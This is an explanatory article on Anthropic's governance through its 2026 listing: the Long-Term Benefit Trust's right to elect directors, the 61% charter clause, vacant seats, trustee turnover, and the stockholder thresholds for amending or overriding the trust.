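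The trust still had a majority of one seat on the larger board, but its share of the seats fell from 60% to about 57%. The smaller share doesn't affect ordinary votes, but it can matter when a decision needs more than a simple majority.

### The 61% clause

For a time, Anthropic's charter gave the preferred director's vote more weight than other directors' votes on certain matters, as Delaware law allows. Between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause about matters listed in its Investors' Rights Agreement, which was then private. To approve one of them, the board might need either the preferred director's vote or the votes of at least 61% of the directors then serving, presumably on top of the usual majority. The clause applied as long as the preferred holders had the right to elect a director.

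Drake Thomas, who paid Delaware $60 for a copy of the March 2025 charter, pointed out the clause later that year. Another reader, who had collected nearly all the earlier versions, said he hadn't noticed it.

Three of five directors is 60%, so a bare majority elected by the trust would have fallen just short. Since 61% of five is 3.05, and directors cast whole votes, the board would have needed four. The effect depends on how many directors are serving:

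| Directors serving | Votes for a majority of them | Votes for 61% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |

The 61% clause made a difference on a full board of five or seven. With four or six directors, any majority already exceeds 61%, so the clause would have added nothing if everyone attended. On a board of five, any threshold above 60% and up to 80% would have had the same effect, and 61% is the lowest whole number in that range. The drafters may well have chosen it with a three-to-two vote in mind.

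If the trust had filled all three of its seats on the five-person board, its directors would still have needed one more vote to approve anything on the Investors' Rights Agreement's list. They could have gotten it from Razavi, which would have satisfied the first condition, or from the common holders' director, which would have brought the total to 80%. Those two could have blocked the decision only by voting together, even though they would have lost an ordinary vote three to two.

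Thomas concluded that three directors elected by the trust couldn't take some actions on their own. He thought these might plausibly include dismissing the chief executive, depending on an agreement he couldn't read. He found this somewhat concerning and moderately lowered his estimate of the trust's formal power, but warned that the charter was hard to interpret and that he might be missing something important. He worried more about the trustees' expertise in AI safety and how engaged they were than about their formal powers.

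His guess about the chief executive is reasonable. Investors in start-ups often negotiate lists of decisions that need their director's approval, which can include large debts, deals with insiders, and hiring or dismissing senior executives. If dismissal was on Anthropic's list and Dario Amodei held the one common seat, the trust's three directors would in practice have needed Razavi to agree. This would have been true even if Amodei had stepped aside because of his conflict of interest, since the clause counted all serving directors, not just those who voted, and three votes out of five would still have been 60%.

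The clause also restrained directors whom the trust had not elected. Any three directors who disagreed with Razavi, including a group led by the founders, would have needed a fourth. In March 2025 the trust's appointees were still a minority of the board, so at that time it restrained the other directors at least as much.

The clause may never have restrained a majority elected by the trust. The trust's appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when they held four of seven seats. That is about 57%, so they too would have needed another director's vote if the clause still applied. Anthropic removed it at some point between March 2025 and September 2026, since loops reported that the September version no longer included it.

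Another rule let a minority of the board protect the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that under the June 2024 charter, changing the trust's rights required the approval of at least 75% of the board and a supermajority of stockholders. On a five-person board, 75% also means four votes, so any two directors could block such a change. The 61% clause could still stop the trust's directors from using their majority to do something new.

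### What the preferred director kept

After the clause was removed, loops found one special power for the preferred director in the September 2026 charter. A simple majority of the board could issue new authorised stock, but anti-dilution provisions would apply if she didn't approve certain kinds of stock issuance, such as shares for a new employee option plan. Such provisions typically let preferred holders convert each of their shares into more common shares, which shifts the cost of the new stock onto the common holders.

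This gave her some bargaining power, but not a veto. The board could still go ahead if it accepted the consequences, many of which would fall on the founders and employees who held common stock. Her power also concerned the division of ownership, not decisions such as whether to release a model.

She may have had further powers under the Investors' Rights Agreement, and loops thought this likely. The standard form, NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), is a contract between a company and its investors that includes promises about what the company will do after the investment. For example, a company could promise not to borrow above a certain amount without the preferred director's consent. Removing the 61% clause from the charter wouldn't by itself cancel a promise like that.

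The board can't validly approve a decision without any vote the charter requires. If it breaks a contract with investors, though, they can sue the company, and a court may award them money or order the company to comply. Directors might take that risk if they thought a decision important enough.

### The chief executive's extra vote

The March 2025 charter already gave the chief executive an additional vote to break ties, in the same paragraph as the 61% clause. He loses that vote if he has a conflict of interest or is otherwise "not disinterested".

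The seat left empty in May 2026 made ties possible, but a full board of five or seven can also tie if one director is absent or abstains. If one of the trust's four directors on a board of seven recused themselves, the other six could split evenly, and the chief executive could break the tie.

This could be a practical problem for the trust, because it tends to elect people with careers elsewhere. Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, should probably not vote on a contract between it and Anthropic. Kreps's departure may be a more serious example, since loops presumed that he left the board because of a conflict of interest.

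Because a tied motion fails, the extra vote changes the result only when the chief executive wants a motion to pass. On a board of six, he could pass a motion with the support of two other directors, while the other directors would need four votes to pass one he opposed. He couldn't use the extra vote to overturn a four-to-two decision.

The tie-breaking rule prevents deadlock when a company must decide quickly, and the chief executive usually knows the business best. But a neutral chair or an independent director could also break ties. By choosing the chief executive, Anthropic favoured the person whose decisions the board is supposed to oversee.

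The exception for conflicts limits this. Besides a vote on his dismissal, it would almost certainly cover votes on his pay or on a contract with a business he owned. It probably wouldn't cover a decision that merely changed the value of his Anthropic stock, because that would affect other shareholders the same way.

The exception removes only his extra vote. Whether he can still cast his ordinary vote as a director depends on general company law and the board's own practice. The wording doesn't specify who decides whether he has a conflict, so if directors disagreed about that during a close vote, they might have to ask a court.

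The chief executive's extra vote would probably not have been enough to satisfy the 61% clause. The charter treated proportions of directors as proportions of votes, so that his extra vote would count. If four directors split evenly, his side would have three votes out of five, or 60%. If six directors split evenly, it would have four out of seven, or 57%. On this reading, he would still have needed Razavi's vote for anything on the list.

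### Which investors could vote

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held no voting shares, so they could not vote for any of these directors. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at about $74 billion in April 2026, according to a company filing cited in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). It held $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in notes convertible into shares. According to court documents, Google owned roughly 14% of the company and was contractually limited to 15%.

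When Anthropic listed in November, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all still in a non-voting class called Class N, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon had more notes that it couldn't yet convert, because it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%.

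An investor could therefore own a seventh of Anthropic and have no say in who became the preferred director, while a venture capital firm with a much smaller stake helped choose her because it held voting shares.

Non-voting stock also gives the remaining votes more weight. If 28% of a company's shares have no vote, someone whose voting shares make up 10% of all shares casts about 14% of the votes (10 divided by 72). Each time Anthropic raised money by selling non-voting shares, it diluted existing holders' claims on its profits without diluting their votes. This helped the voting preferred holders as well as the founders.

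Companies can influence Anthropic without votes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over several years, regardless of how much computing it uses. Lichtenberg reports that sales through cloud marketplaces, such as those run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic is likely to listen to suppliers of that size. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares don't, but that this isn't evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

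That influence works differently from a board seat. Amazon could offer better or worse terms for its chips, and Anthropic's directors would have to take that into account, but it couldn't replace a director who rejected its offer. Among shareholders, only those with voting stock could do that, and outsiders know much less about them. Nolan lists Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers, along with state investment funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The investors on that list didn't necessarily hold voting stock. In 2024 Stein-Perlman called the question of who controlled each kind of stock crucial and still open.

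The common holders' votes are also hard to count. The charter's phrase "Voting Common Stock" suggests that some common stock had no vote, and employees with options normally can't vote until they use them to buy shares. The founders had no special voting stock before the listing. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the plan to create some would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time. The Amodeis' seats therefore depended on whether the founders and any employees who supported them held enough ordinary voting shares.

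Dario Amodei could also vote some shares that he didn't own. Rijo reported that the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 include two irrevocable proxies, which give him the votes of two charities that hold stock in the company. A charity that receives donated shares normally gets both the votes and the financial value, but under these agreements the charities kept only the financial value.

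## How the trust's seats were filled from 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023, when the trust was due to elect its first director, and November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares, the trust usually had at least one fewer director in office than it had the right to elect. The table shows how many seats the trust could fill and how many directors it had in office, counting each director from the date their appointment was announced.

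| Period | Seats the trust could fill | Trust-elected directors | Other directors | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| End of May to June 2024 | 1 | 1 (Kreps joins) | 3 | 0 |
| July to October 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| End of May 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | 2 (Hastings joins) | 3 | 1 |
| February to April 2026 | 4 | 3 (Liddell joins; inferred) | 3 | 1 |
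| April to May 2026 | 4 | 4 (Narasimhan joins) | 3 | 0 |
| From May 2026 | 4 | 3 (Kreps leaves) | 3 | 1 |

If each seat open to the trust is counted once at the end of each of the 39 months from September 2023 to November 2026, the total is 103. The trust had filled 61 of those, or about 59%. It had filled every seat open to it at the end of only three months, May 2024, June 2024 and April 2026.

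The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board at 25 of the month-ends, starting with November 2024, but it had a majority in office at only one of them, April 2026.

### Jay Kreps and Luke Muehlhauser's seat

In May 2024 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data infrastructure company Confluent, to the company's board, about eight months later than planned. Anthropic praised his record of building technology companies and expected him to help with products for its growing number of business customers. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said Kreps would guide the company as it grew while upholding its commitment to safe AI.

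Anthropic reported in the same notice that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The board, which had consisted of Muehlhauser, Yasmin Razavi and the two Amodeis, therefore still had four members after the change.

Kreps more likely filled a seat that the trust already had the right to fill than took Muehlhauser's, which would have left Muehlhauser's vacant. The trust had the right to one of the board's five seats but had never used that right, and Anthropic introduced Muehlhauser's departure with the word "separately". Anthropic didn't say who had elected Muehlhauser.

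In mid-2024 a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the trust hadn't elected anyone to replace him. If the complaint came before July, it was slightly early, because the charter let the trust elect only one director until then, and the trust had just done so. The trust could elect a second director from July, but it left the seat empty for most of another year.

### Reed Hastings and the third seat

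Reed Hastings joined the board on 28 May 2025, the day Investing.com published *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors* (2025). Anthropic again said the trust had appointed him. Shah said the trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg.

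The board now had five members again. The trust had elected two of them, although it had been entitled to elect three since November 2024. Shareholders were entitled to elect only two, but Razavi and both Amodeis were still on the board. Unless Anthropic had changed how the charter divided the seats, one of the Amodeis held a seat that the trust had the right to fill.

The trust's third seat was already occupied. A Delaware director normally stays in office until a successor takes over, or until the director resigns or is voted out. On a board of five, the trust could have completed its majority only by electing one of the Amodeis itself or by replacing one of them. Pushing a founder off the board is much more drastic than filling an empty seat, and the trustees may not have wanted to do it.

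This also means that slow recruitment can explain only part of the delay. Even if the trustees had filled Muehlhauser's old seat on the first possible day in July 2024, they would still have had only two directors out of five that November, and would have faced the same question about the Amodeis. Anthropic doesn't appear to have discussed the problem publicly, so this account is based on the charter's division of seats and who was serving on the board.

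### From five directors to seven

Anthropic then enlarged the board, which made room for both Amodeis. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, became the sixth member in February 2026, the month the trust gained its right to a fourth seat. Bloomberg reported his appointment on February 13 in *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

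Anthropic credited the trust with choosing Kreps and Hastings, but not Liddell. In his case, it said only that stockholders and the trust elect the board. When loops later described him as a trust-elected director, it had inferred this by elimination.

Anthropic's next announcement supports that inference. On 14 April 2026, it reported that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. On a seven-member board, that meant at least four directors. Anthropic had already named Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as the trust's choices. Shareholders elected Razavi and both Amodeis, which leaves Liddell as the fourth.

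How Liddell got the seat is less clear. Unless a company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise, Delaware law lets directors elected by a particular class of stock fill that class's vacancies and new seats themselves. So Kreps and Hastings could have chosen Liddell without a vote by the trustees, and Anthropic could still have counted him among the trust's directors. Or the trustees may have elected him in the ordinary way and Anthropic didn't mention it.

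For the two months between Liddell's arrival and Narasimhan's, the board had three directors from the trust's side and three from the shareholders'. Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's side a four-to-three majority. Shah said then that the trust's role was to appoint directors who would make sure Anthropic balanced its commitment to stockholders with its public benefit mission. He said Narasimhan's record with "breakthrough science" showed the outlook the trust wanted. Daniela Amodei noted that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries.

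The four directors the trust chose have all led or helped run large organisations, and none made a career in AI safety research. Their backgrounds fit the role Shah described, which calls for judgement about a company's obligations as well as its technology. Given those backgrounds, they would probably need Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret the results of a difficult safety test.

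### Kreps's resignation and the three-to-three board

The trust's majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, after two years on the board, leaving three trust-elected directors and three others. The trust still had the right to elect four of seven directors, but with the fourth seat empty, the board could tie. The charter's tie-breaking rule usually lets the chief executive decide a tied vote.

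The trust had the right to four of the seven seats, the smallest possible majority, so losing one director would end its majority in office. When Kreps left, the trust's directors no longer outnumbered the shareholders' directors, although the shareholders' side had not gained a seat. This change required no shareholder vote or charter amendment.

As Anthropic's listing approached, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the record and asked whether the trust actually elected a majority of the board. His answer was "Kinda". That is fair, because the trust has had the right to elect a majority continuously since November 2024, but the directors it elected held a majority for only part of one spring.

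Public descriptions of the trust often confuse its right to elect a majority of the board with its having done so. In October 2026, Kahn wrote that the trust's stock gave it the right to elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority", although the trust had been able to elect a majority for almost two years. Anthropic was more careful in the filing for its listing that month, writing that the trust's directors would make up "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. The authorised number includes empty seats, so the statement was consistent with the trust's directors being only half of those serving.

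The seat was most likely still vacant when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about six months after Kreps left. It was empty on 7 October, when loops wrote that the trust "should really get on filling" it, and there is no sign that the trust has done so since. Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no new director among its latest entries on 10 November, and the company did not mention one on 20 November, when it reported that it had completed its stock market listing. Anthropic had announced all four of the trust's earlier directors, so it would probably have announced a fifth.

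### Turnover among the trustees

The trustees have changed more often than the directors they choose. The trust hasn't had its full five trustees since December 2023.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah are the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
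| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and Christiano is an AI safety researcher. The commenter who brought up Muehlhauser's seat found it "pretty concerning" that the trust had replaced neither of them by mid-2024. About a year later, 18 months after Matheny left, the trust appointed Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

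The dates give only limited support to the idea that these gaps slowed the election of directors. The trust missed its planned first election in September 2023, when all five original trustees were still in place. Later, it had only three trustees when each of the four directors was appointed. From June 2025 to January 2026, the trust had four trustees, but no new director joined the board.

Announcements come at the end of a search, so these dates don't show which trustees conducted it. Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment only three weeks after Bahl and Robinson left, so the two may well have helped choose him. Still, three trustees were evidently enough to complete an appointment.

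Turnover could have slowed the trust's work without stopping it. For more than a year, three trustees had to look for both directors and new trustees while running other organisations. Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Bahl led the development charity Evidence Action, and Robinson led the Centre for Effective Altruism. New trustees also have to learn about the company before they can judge what its board needs. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah thanked them for helping to build the trust "from the ground up", which he said included appointing Kreps and Hastings (Anthropic, 2026).

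Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had an especially short term on the trust. He joined in January 2026 and planned to move to Stanford University that summer, after leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) places the appointment amid a Pentagon blacklisting of the company and disputes over export controls.

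He went directly from overseeing Anthropic to working for it. He was one of three trustees when the trust appointed Narasimhan, and there is no public evidence that he was discussing a job with the company then. But trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the prospect of a senior job there could give a trustee a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that concern.

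Bernanke's arrival in July gave the trust four members, and Anthropic said it would add a fifth, according to 杨 in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Cuéllar then left, which opened a second vacancy, and Stubbs filled one of the two in October. At the end of that month, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the four trustees as Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs.

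Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The others now on the trust have worked in national security, economics and physics, and it doesn't seem to have had a specialist in AI safety research since Christiano left. Stubbs has come closest to studying AI directly, having written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question.

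### Possible reasons for the slow appointments

Neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have explained publicly why the appointments took so long. Anthropic gave no reason for the timing when it announced Kreps, Hastings or Narasimhan. When it announced Kreps, it also didn't mention that the trust had planned an earlier election.

The search may have been hard because many good candidates have conflicts of interest. Conflicts can also arise after someone joins, as may have happened to Kreps if loops was right about why he resigned. The trustees were able to attract prominent people in 2026, when they recruited Bernanke and Stubbs while Kreps's old seat stayed empty. But a trustee doesn't share a director's legal responsibility for running the company, so someone might agree to be a trustee but not a director.

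The trustees may also have been in no hurry. If they agreed with the board's decisions, they had little immediate reason to add a director who would probably vote the same way. They might have preferred to wait for an excellent candidate, since removing a poor director would be awkward. Waiting would have been reasonable for a seat or two on a quiet board, but riskier for the seat that decided whether the trust had a majority.

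The vacancies don't show that Anthropic's leaders or investors discouraged the trustees from making appointments. An empty seat shows only that the trust hadn't used its power to fill it, which is equally consistent with a difficult search, a lack of urgency or outside pressure. Stronger evidence of obstruction would be the company's refusal to seat someone the trust had elected, a lawsuit over a seat, or a complaint from a former trustee, but none of these has become public.

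Bahl and Robinson were trustees for the whole period from the first missed election until January 2026, and both praised the company when they left. Bahl said she was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders approached safety, and Robinson was glad that the company was run by people who cared about its mission. Their praise suggests that Anthropic's leaders had not prevented them from doing their job, but the remarks appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, and people seldom air grievances in a farewell statement.

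Pressure could also be too mild for outsiders to detect. The trustees consult Anthropic about new trustees, and when Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, he mentioned that he had talked with both Amodeis. If similar conversations take place about possible directors, a founder's lack of enthusiasm might lead the trustees to look for someone else. They would still have the legal power to elect the original candidate, and outsiders would see only that the seat was vacant.

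The third seat on the old five-person board is the hardest to interpret. If one of the Amodeis held it, the trust could presumably have insisted on its right to elect someone else. Electing someone without forcing out a founder would have required a larger board, and the trustees had to wait for Anthropic to add seats because their stock gave them no vote on the board's size. The public record doesn't show whether they ever asked for more seats or for a founder to leave.

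## How shareholders can change or end the trust's power

If enough shareholders agreed, they could change or end the trust's rights, even if the trustees objected. Anthropic disclosed this in 2023 but didn't reveal how many votes it would take. Outsiders learned the figures in June 2024, when Stein-Perlman quoted the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. A new charter replaced those rules when the company listed in November 2026.

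### Who had to agree to a change

The Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company shared one set of procedures for any amendment that could materially alter the trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues describe three:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change together.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one without the stockholders, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
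- A supermajority of stockholders (a share well above half) could make a change without the trustees.

The amendment procedure for trustees and directors let them correct mistakes quickly. It expired in November 2024, when the trust gained the right to elect a board majority, even though only one of the trust's directors was then in office. The cut-off was probably meant to stop trustees who could choose most of the directors from using the procedure to enlarge their own powers. Even before it expired, the procedure was probably more useful for changing the Trust Agreement than the charter, since Delaware law normally requires a stockholder vote to amend a charter.

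After November 2024, any material change to the trust required the stockholders' approval. The fourth seat the trust gained in February 2026 probably came from an agreement between stockholders and trustees, because it changed how the charter divided the board and kept the trust's majority intact.

Morley and colleagues call the procedure that stockholders could use alone "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Investors had some reason to want one, because the trustees own no shares and choose their own successors. Without it, investors would have had little recourse against trustees who ruined the company while following the trust's rules. But Anthropic created the trust partly to withstand pressure from stockholders, and in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman objected that the company hadn't shown that the trust could do anything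 stockholders disliked. The objection is more serious if the failsafe was easy to use.

### The Transfer Approval Threshold

The charter called the required stockholder vote the Transfer Approval Threshold. Stockholders could reach it by winning a separate vote in each of three groups, or by winning a large enough share of the company's total votes. The required figures changed in November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date.

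| Test | Whose votes count | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group test (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Company-wide test | All stock with a general vote, except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

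These are percentages of all the shares in existence, not of the votes cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Amazon and Google had no say because neither test counted non-voting preferred stock. Employees' shares counted only in the company-wide test, since the group test included common stock only if a founder held it. The March 2025 charter kept the same percentages.

The separate vote for Series A holders gave a small group a lot of influence. Anthropic's investors in 2021 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Holders of half the Series A stock could block a change under the group test, however much money later investors had put in. Under the company-wide test, they had only their share of the total vote.

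### Which coalitions could reach it

A hypothetical example shows how the two tests interact. Suppose Anthropic has 100 votes in total, excluding Class T. The founders hold 32, employees 16, Series A investors 12, and later investors with voting preferred stock 40.

| Who supports the change | Votes | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 founder votes, 7 Series A, 21 later investors | 45 | Passes | Fails |
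| 24 founder votes, 6 Series A, 30 later investors | 60 | Fails | Passes |
| All investors and employees, no founders | 68 | Fails | Fails |
| All investors and employees, 7 founder votes | 75 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except one later investor with 16 votes | 84 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the Series A investors | 88 | Passes | Passes |

Before November 2025, stockholders with 45% of the votes could have changed the trust's rights, as long as they had a majority in each of the three groups. Under the later rule, stockholders need at least 60 votes to do so.

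The coalition with 60 votes passes the later test but fails the earlier one because it has exactly half of the Series A stock, and the charter's wording changed from "a majority" of that stock to "at least fifty percent". The change would matter only when a coalition has exactly half, but it slightly lowered one requirement while the others were raised.

Large investors gained the most from the change. Under the earlier rule, an investor with 16 of the later investors' 40 votes couldn't have blocked an amendment that everyone else supported. From November 2025 that investor could, because the other 24 votes are only 60% of the group and the 84 votes in favor are just short of 85% of all votes.

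In this example, the founders have 32 votes, so they can block any change if they vote together. If they had only 14, the other shareholders could use their 86 votes to overrule them through the company-wide test, even under the later rule. The group test protected the founders however small their stake became. Under the company-wide test, however, each sale of new voting shares to outsiders would have weakened their ability to defend the trust, while sales of non-voting shares left it unchanged.

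Stein-Perlman tried to do this calculation with the real numbers, but concluded that public information wasn't enough, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes and he couldn't tell which investors held them. At first he called the threshold "pretty low" until November 2025, but after learning more about the company's shares, he tentatively decided it was "super reasonable".

### When the threshold rose

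In 2023, Anthropic described the failsafe as requiring "sufficiently large supermajorities" that would increase as the trust's power phased in. Stein-Perlman thought this would be "odd and misleading" as a description of the charter, though he allowed that Anthropic might have meant the Trust Agreement. His complaint seems fair, because the earlier group test required only simple majorities. The threshold didn't rise when the trust gained its second or third seat, and its only increase came a year after the phase-in had finished.

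From November 2024 to November 2025, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, while stockholders could still cancel that right under the easier rule. The trust didn't elect a majority of directors until April 2026, so investors couldn't observe one while the easier rule applied. Anthropic may still have wanted a trial year, since investors could learn little about a trust with a majority until it had one. Morley and colleagues explain the rising threshold by the "accumulation of experience" and by the growing need for commitment as the company's technology becomes more powerful.

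### The board's vote

Stockholders couldn't amend the charter by themselves. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and a simple majority of directors is usually enough. The June 2024 charter raised this to 75% of directors for changes to the trust's rights. According to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the 75% requirement applied to any change to Article IV(D), which covers Class T stock, or to the article on amendments. The post numbers the amendments article IX in its main text and XI in its outline of the charter. The outline is probably right, since it goes through the charter in order and gives a page number.

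On a five-member board, the trust needed to have elected two directors to block an amendment, because the other three made up only 60% of the board. If it had elected only one, the other four made up 80% and could approve the amendment without that director. Stein-Perlman expected the rule to give the trust a great deal of independence once it elected three directors. The trust could have had the power to block amendments from July 2024, before it could elect a majority, but it lacked a second director until Hastings joined in May 2025.

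This protection depended on how the two directors voted. A trust-elected director who believed that the trust was harming Anthropic could have voted to weaken it. Dario and Daniela Amodei could also have used the rule to stop investors from curbing the trust, even when the trust had nobody on the board.

It isn't clear whether the 75% rule counted empty board seats. This would have mattered in the year before Hastings joined, when the board consisted of Kreps and three directors the trust hadn't elected. If the rule counted only directors in office, those three made up exactly 75% and could have approved a change over Kreps's objection. If it counted all five seats, a change needed four votes, and Kreps could have blocked it alone. The published summary of the rule refers only to "the board", while the separate 61% clause, which Anthropic added to the charter later, counted only directors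 "then serving".

From July 2024, the trustees could have removed the doubt by electing someone to the empty seat, which would have cut the other three directors' share to 60% on either count. The trustees would probably have had some warning of an attempt to change their rights, because Delaware directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent. The others would have needed either Kreps's agreement or a meeting that he could attend. Still, if empty seats didn't count, the trust's right to a majority was poorly protected for about its first six months, because the easier stockholder threshold applied and the trust had only one director to vote against a change.

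Anthropic's board had seven seats in 2026, so 75% meant six votes. If the rule remained in the charter, two directors could have blocked an amendment. The trust had at least three directors from February onwards, which was enough to do so whether or not the charter counted empty seats.

### Whether the charter allowed an override at all

All of this assumes that the charter let stockholders and directors change the trust's rights without its consent. Two people who read different versions of the charter have doubted this.

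Stein-Perlman noticed the problem in June 2024. On his reading, Article IV(D)(4)(b) kept the Class T stock in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and Article IV(D)(5)(a) prevented Anthropic from disempowering the trust while that stock existed. Together these clauses would give the trust a permanent veto, which makes it hard to see why the charter needed such elaborate thresholds for overriding it. He said this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the clause, and set it aside. He later wrote in the comments that it still confused him.

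The 75% board vote and the stockholder threshold protected Article IV(D), but the division of board seats is in Article VIII(B). Anthropic might therefore have been able to give the trust fewer seats by rewriting Article VIII(B), without changing the Class T stock. Stein-Perlman concluded that the same clause, Article IV(D)(5)(a), prevented this. If the clause is weaker than it looks, Anthropic may still be able to reduce the trust's seats this way.

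In October 2026, loops read the September 2026 charter and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T stock into ordinary common stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the Trust Agreement.

Delaware law gives this reading some support. When an amendment would adversely change the special rights of one class of stock, that class normally gets its own vote on the amendment, even if the charter doesn't provide for one. The trust held all the Class T stock, so it could have refused. A charter can avoid this veto by building an override into the stock's terms from the start, for example by making the shares convert automatically if enough other stockholders demand it, but loops looked for this kind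 of provision and didn't find one.

If the trust's consent was always necessary, the thresholds would still have stopped the trustees from giving up the trust's powers on their own. For example, future trustees who wanted to convert the Class T stock because they were friendly with Anthropic's management or tired of the work would also have needed the support of large majorities of founders and investors. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" fits this purpose better than it fits an override, since it suggests approval for the trust to part with its stock.

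This can't be the whole explanation, because Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the documents, say that a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees. Their account fits with loops's reading most simply if stockholders had to change the trust rather than the stock. The charter protected whoever held the Class T stock but didn't determine who ran the trust that held it.

If stockholders with 90% of the votes had wanted to end the trust's influence in the summer of 2026, they would have needed the board's approval to amend the charter. Three of the six directors came from the trust and could have blocked the amendment. But if the Trust Agreement let the same stockholders vote directly to replace the trustees, they could have avoided the board. The new trustees would have owned the same Class T stock and could have used it to replace the three directors. They could also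 have consented to its conversion.

Morley and colleagues don't mention a board vote in their description of the failsafe, which makes it more plausible that stockholders could go around the board. A failsafe that needed approval from 75% of the directors would also have been nearly useless to investors in a dispute with trustees who had already filled several seats. But if stockholders could go around the board, gaining a second director protected only part of the trust's arrangement. Stein-Perlman similarly warned in 2024 that the 75% rule protected the trust from changes to the charter but not necessarily from changes to the Trust Agreement.

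### The power to enforce the trust

Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could also sue the trustees to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues don't specify how large a stake such a group needed or how long the group had to hold it.

Stein-Perlman initially thought this clause sounded like a straightforward way for the company or its investors to subvert the trust. He expected most of their power over the trust to come from the Trust Agreement, especially this clause. He welcomed the later reassurance that such clauses are ordinary Delaware law and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules, but he remained "somewhat suspicious".

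The power to enforce the trust gives stockholders much less control than the power to amend it. Enforcement ordinarily means asking a court to make the trustees follow the trust's existing terms, whereas amendment lets stockholders rewrite them. If a trustee sold a board seat to a competitor of Anthropic, a court could step in. Stockholders would have a much weaker case if the trustees elected a director who wanted to delay a profitable model for more safety tests, because choosing directors is the trustees' job.

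A trust with no beneficiaries needs someone who can enforce it. Anthropic gave that power to itself and its large shareholders, whom the trust is supposed to check, though the trust's founding document could have named an independent person instead. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post wondered why the lawyers hadn't set up a charitable trust, which a state's attorney general can usually enforce on the public's behalf. Anthropic's trust might not have qualified as charitable, because its purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit.

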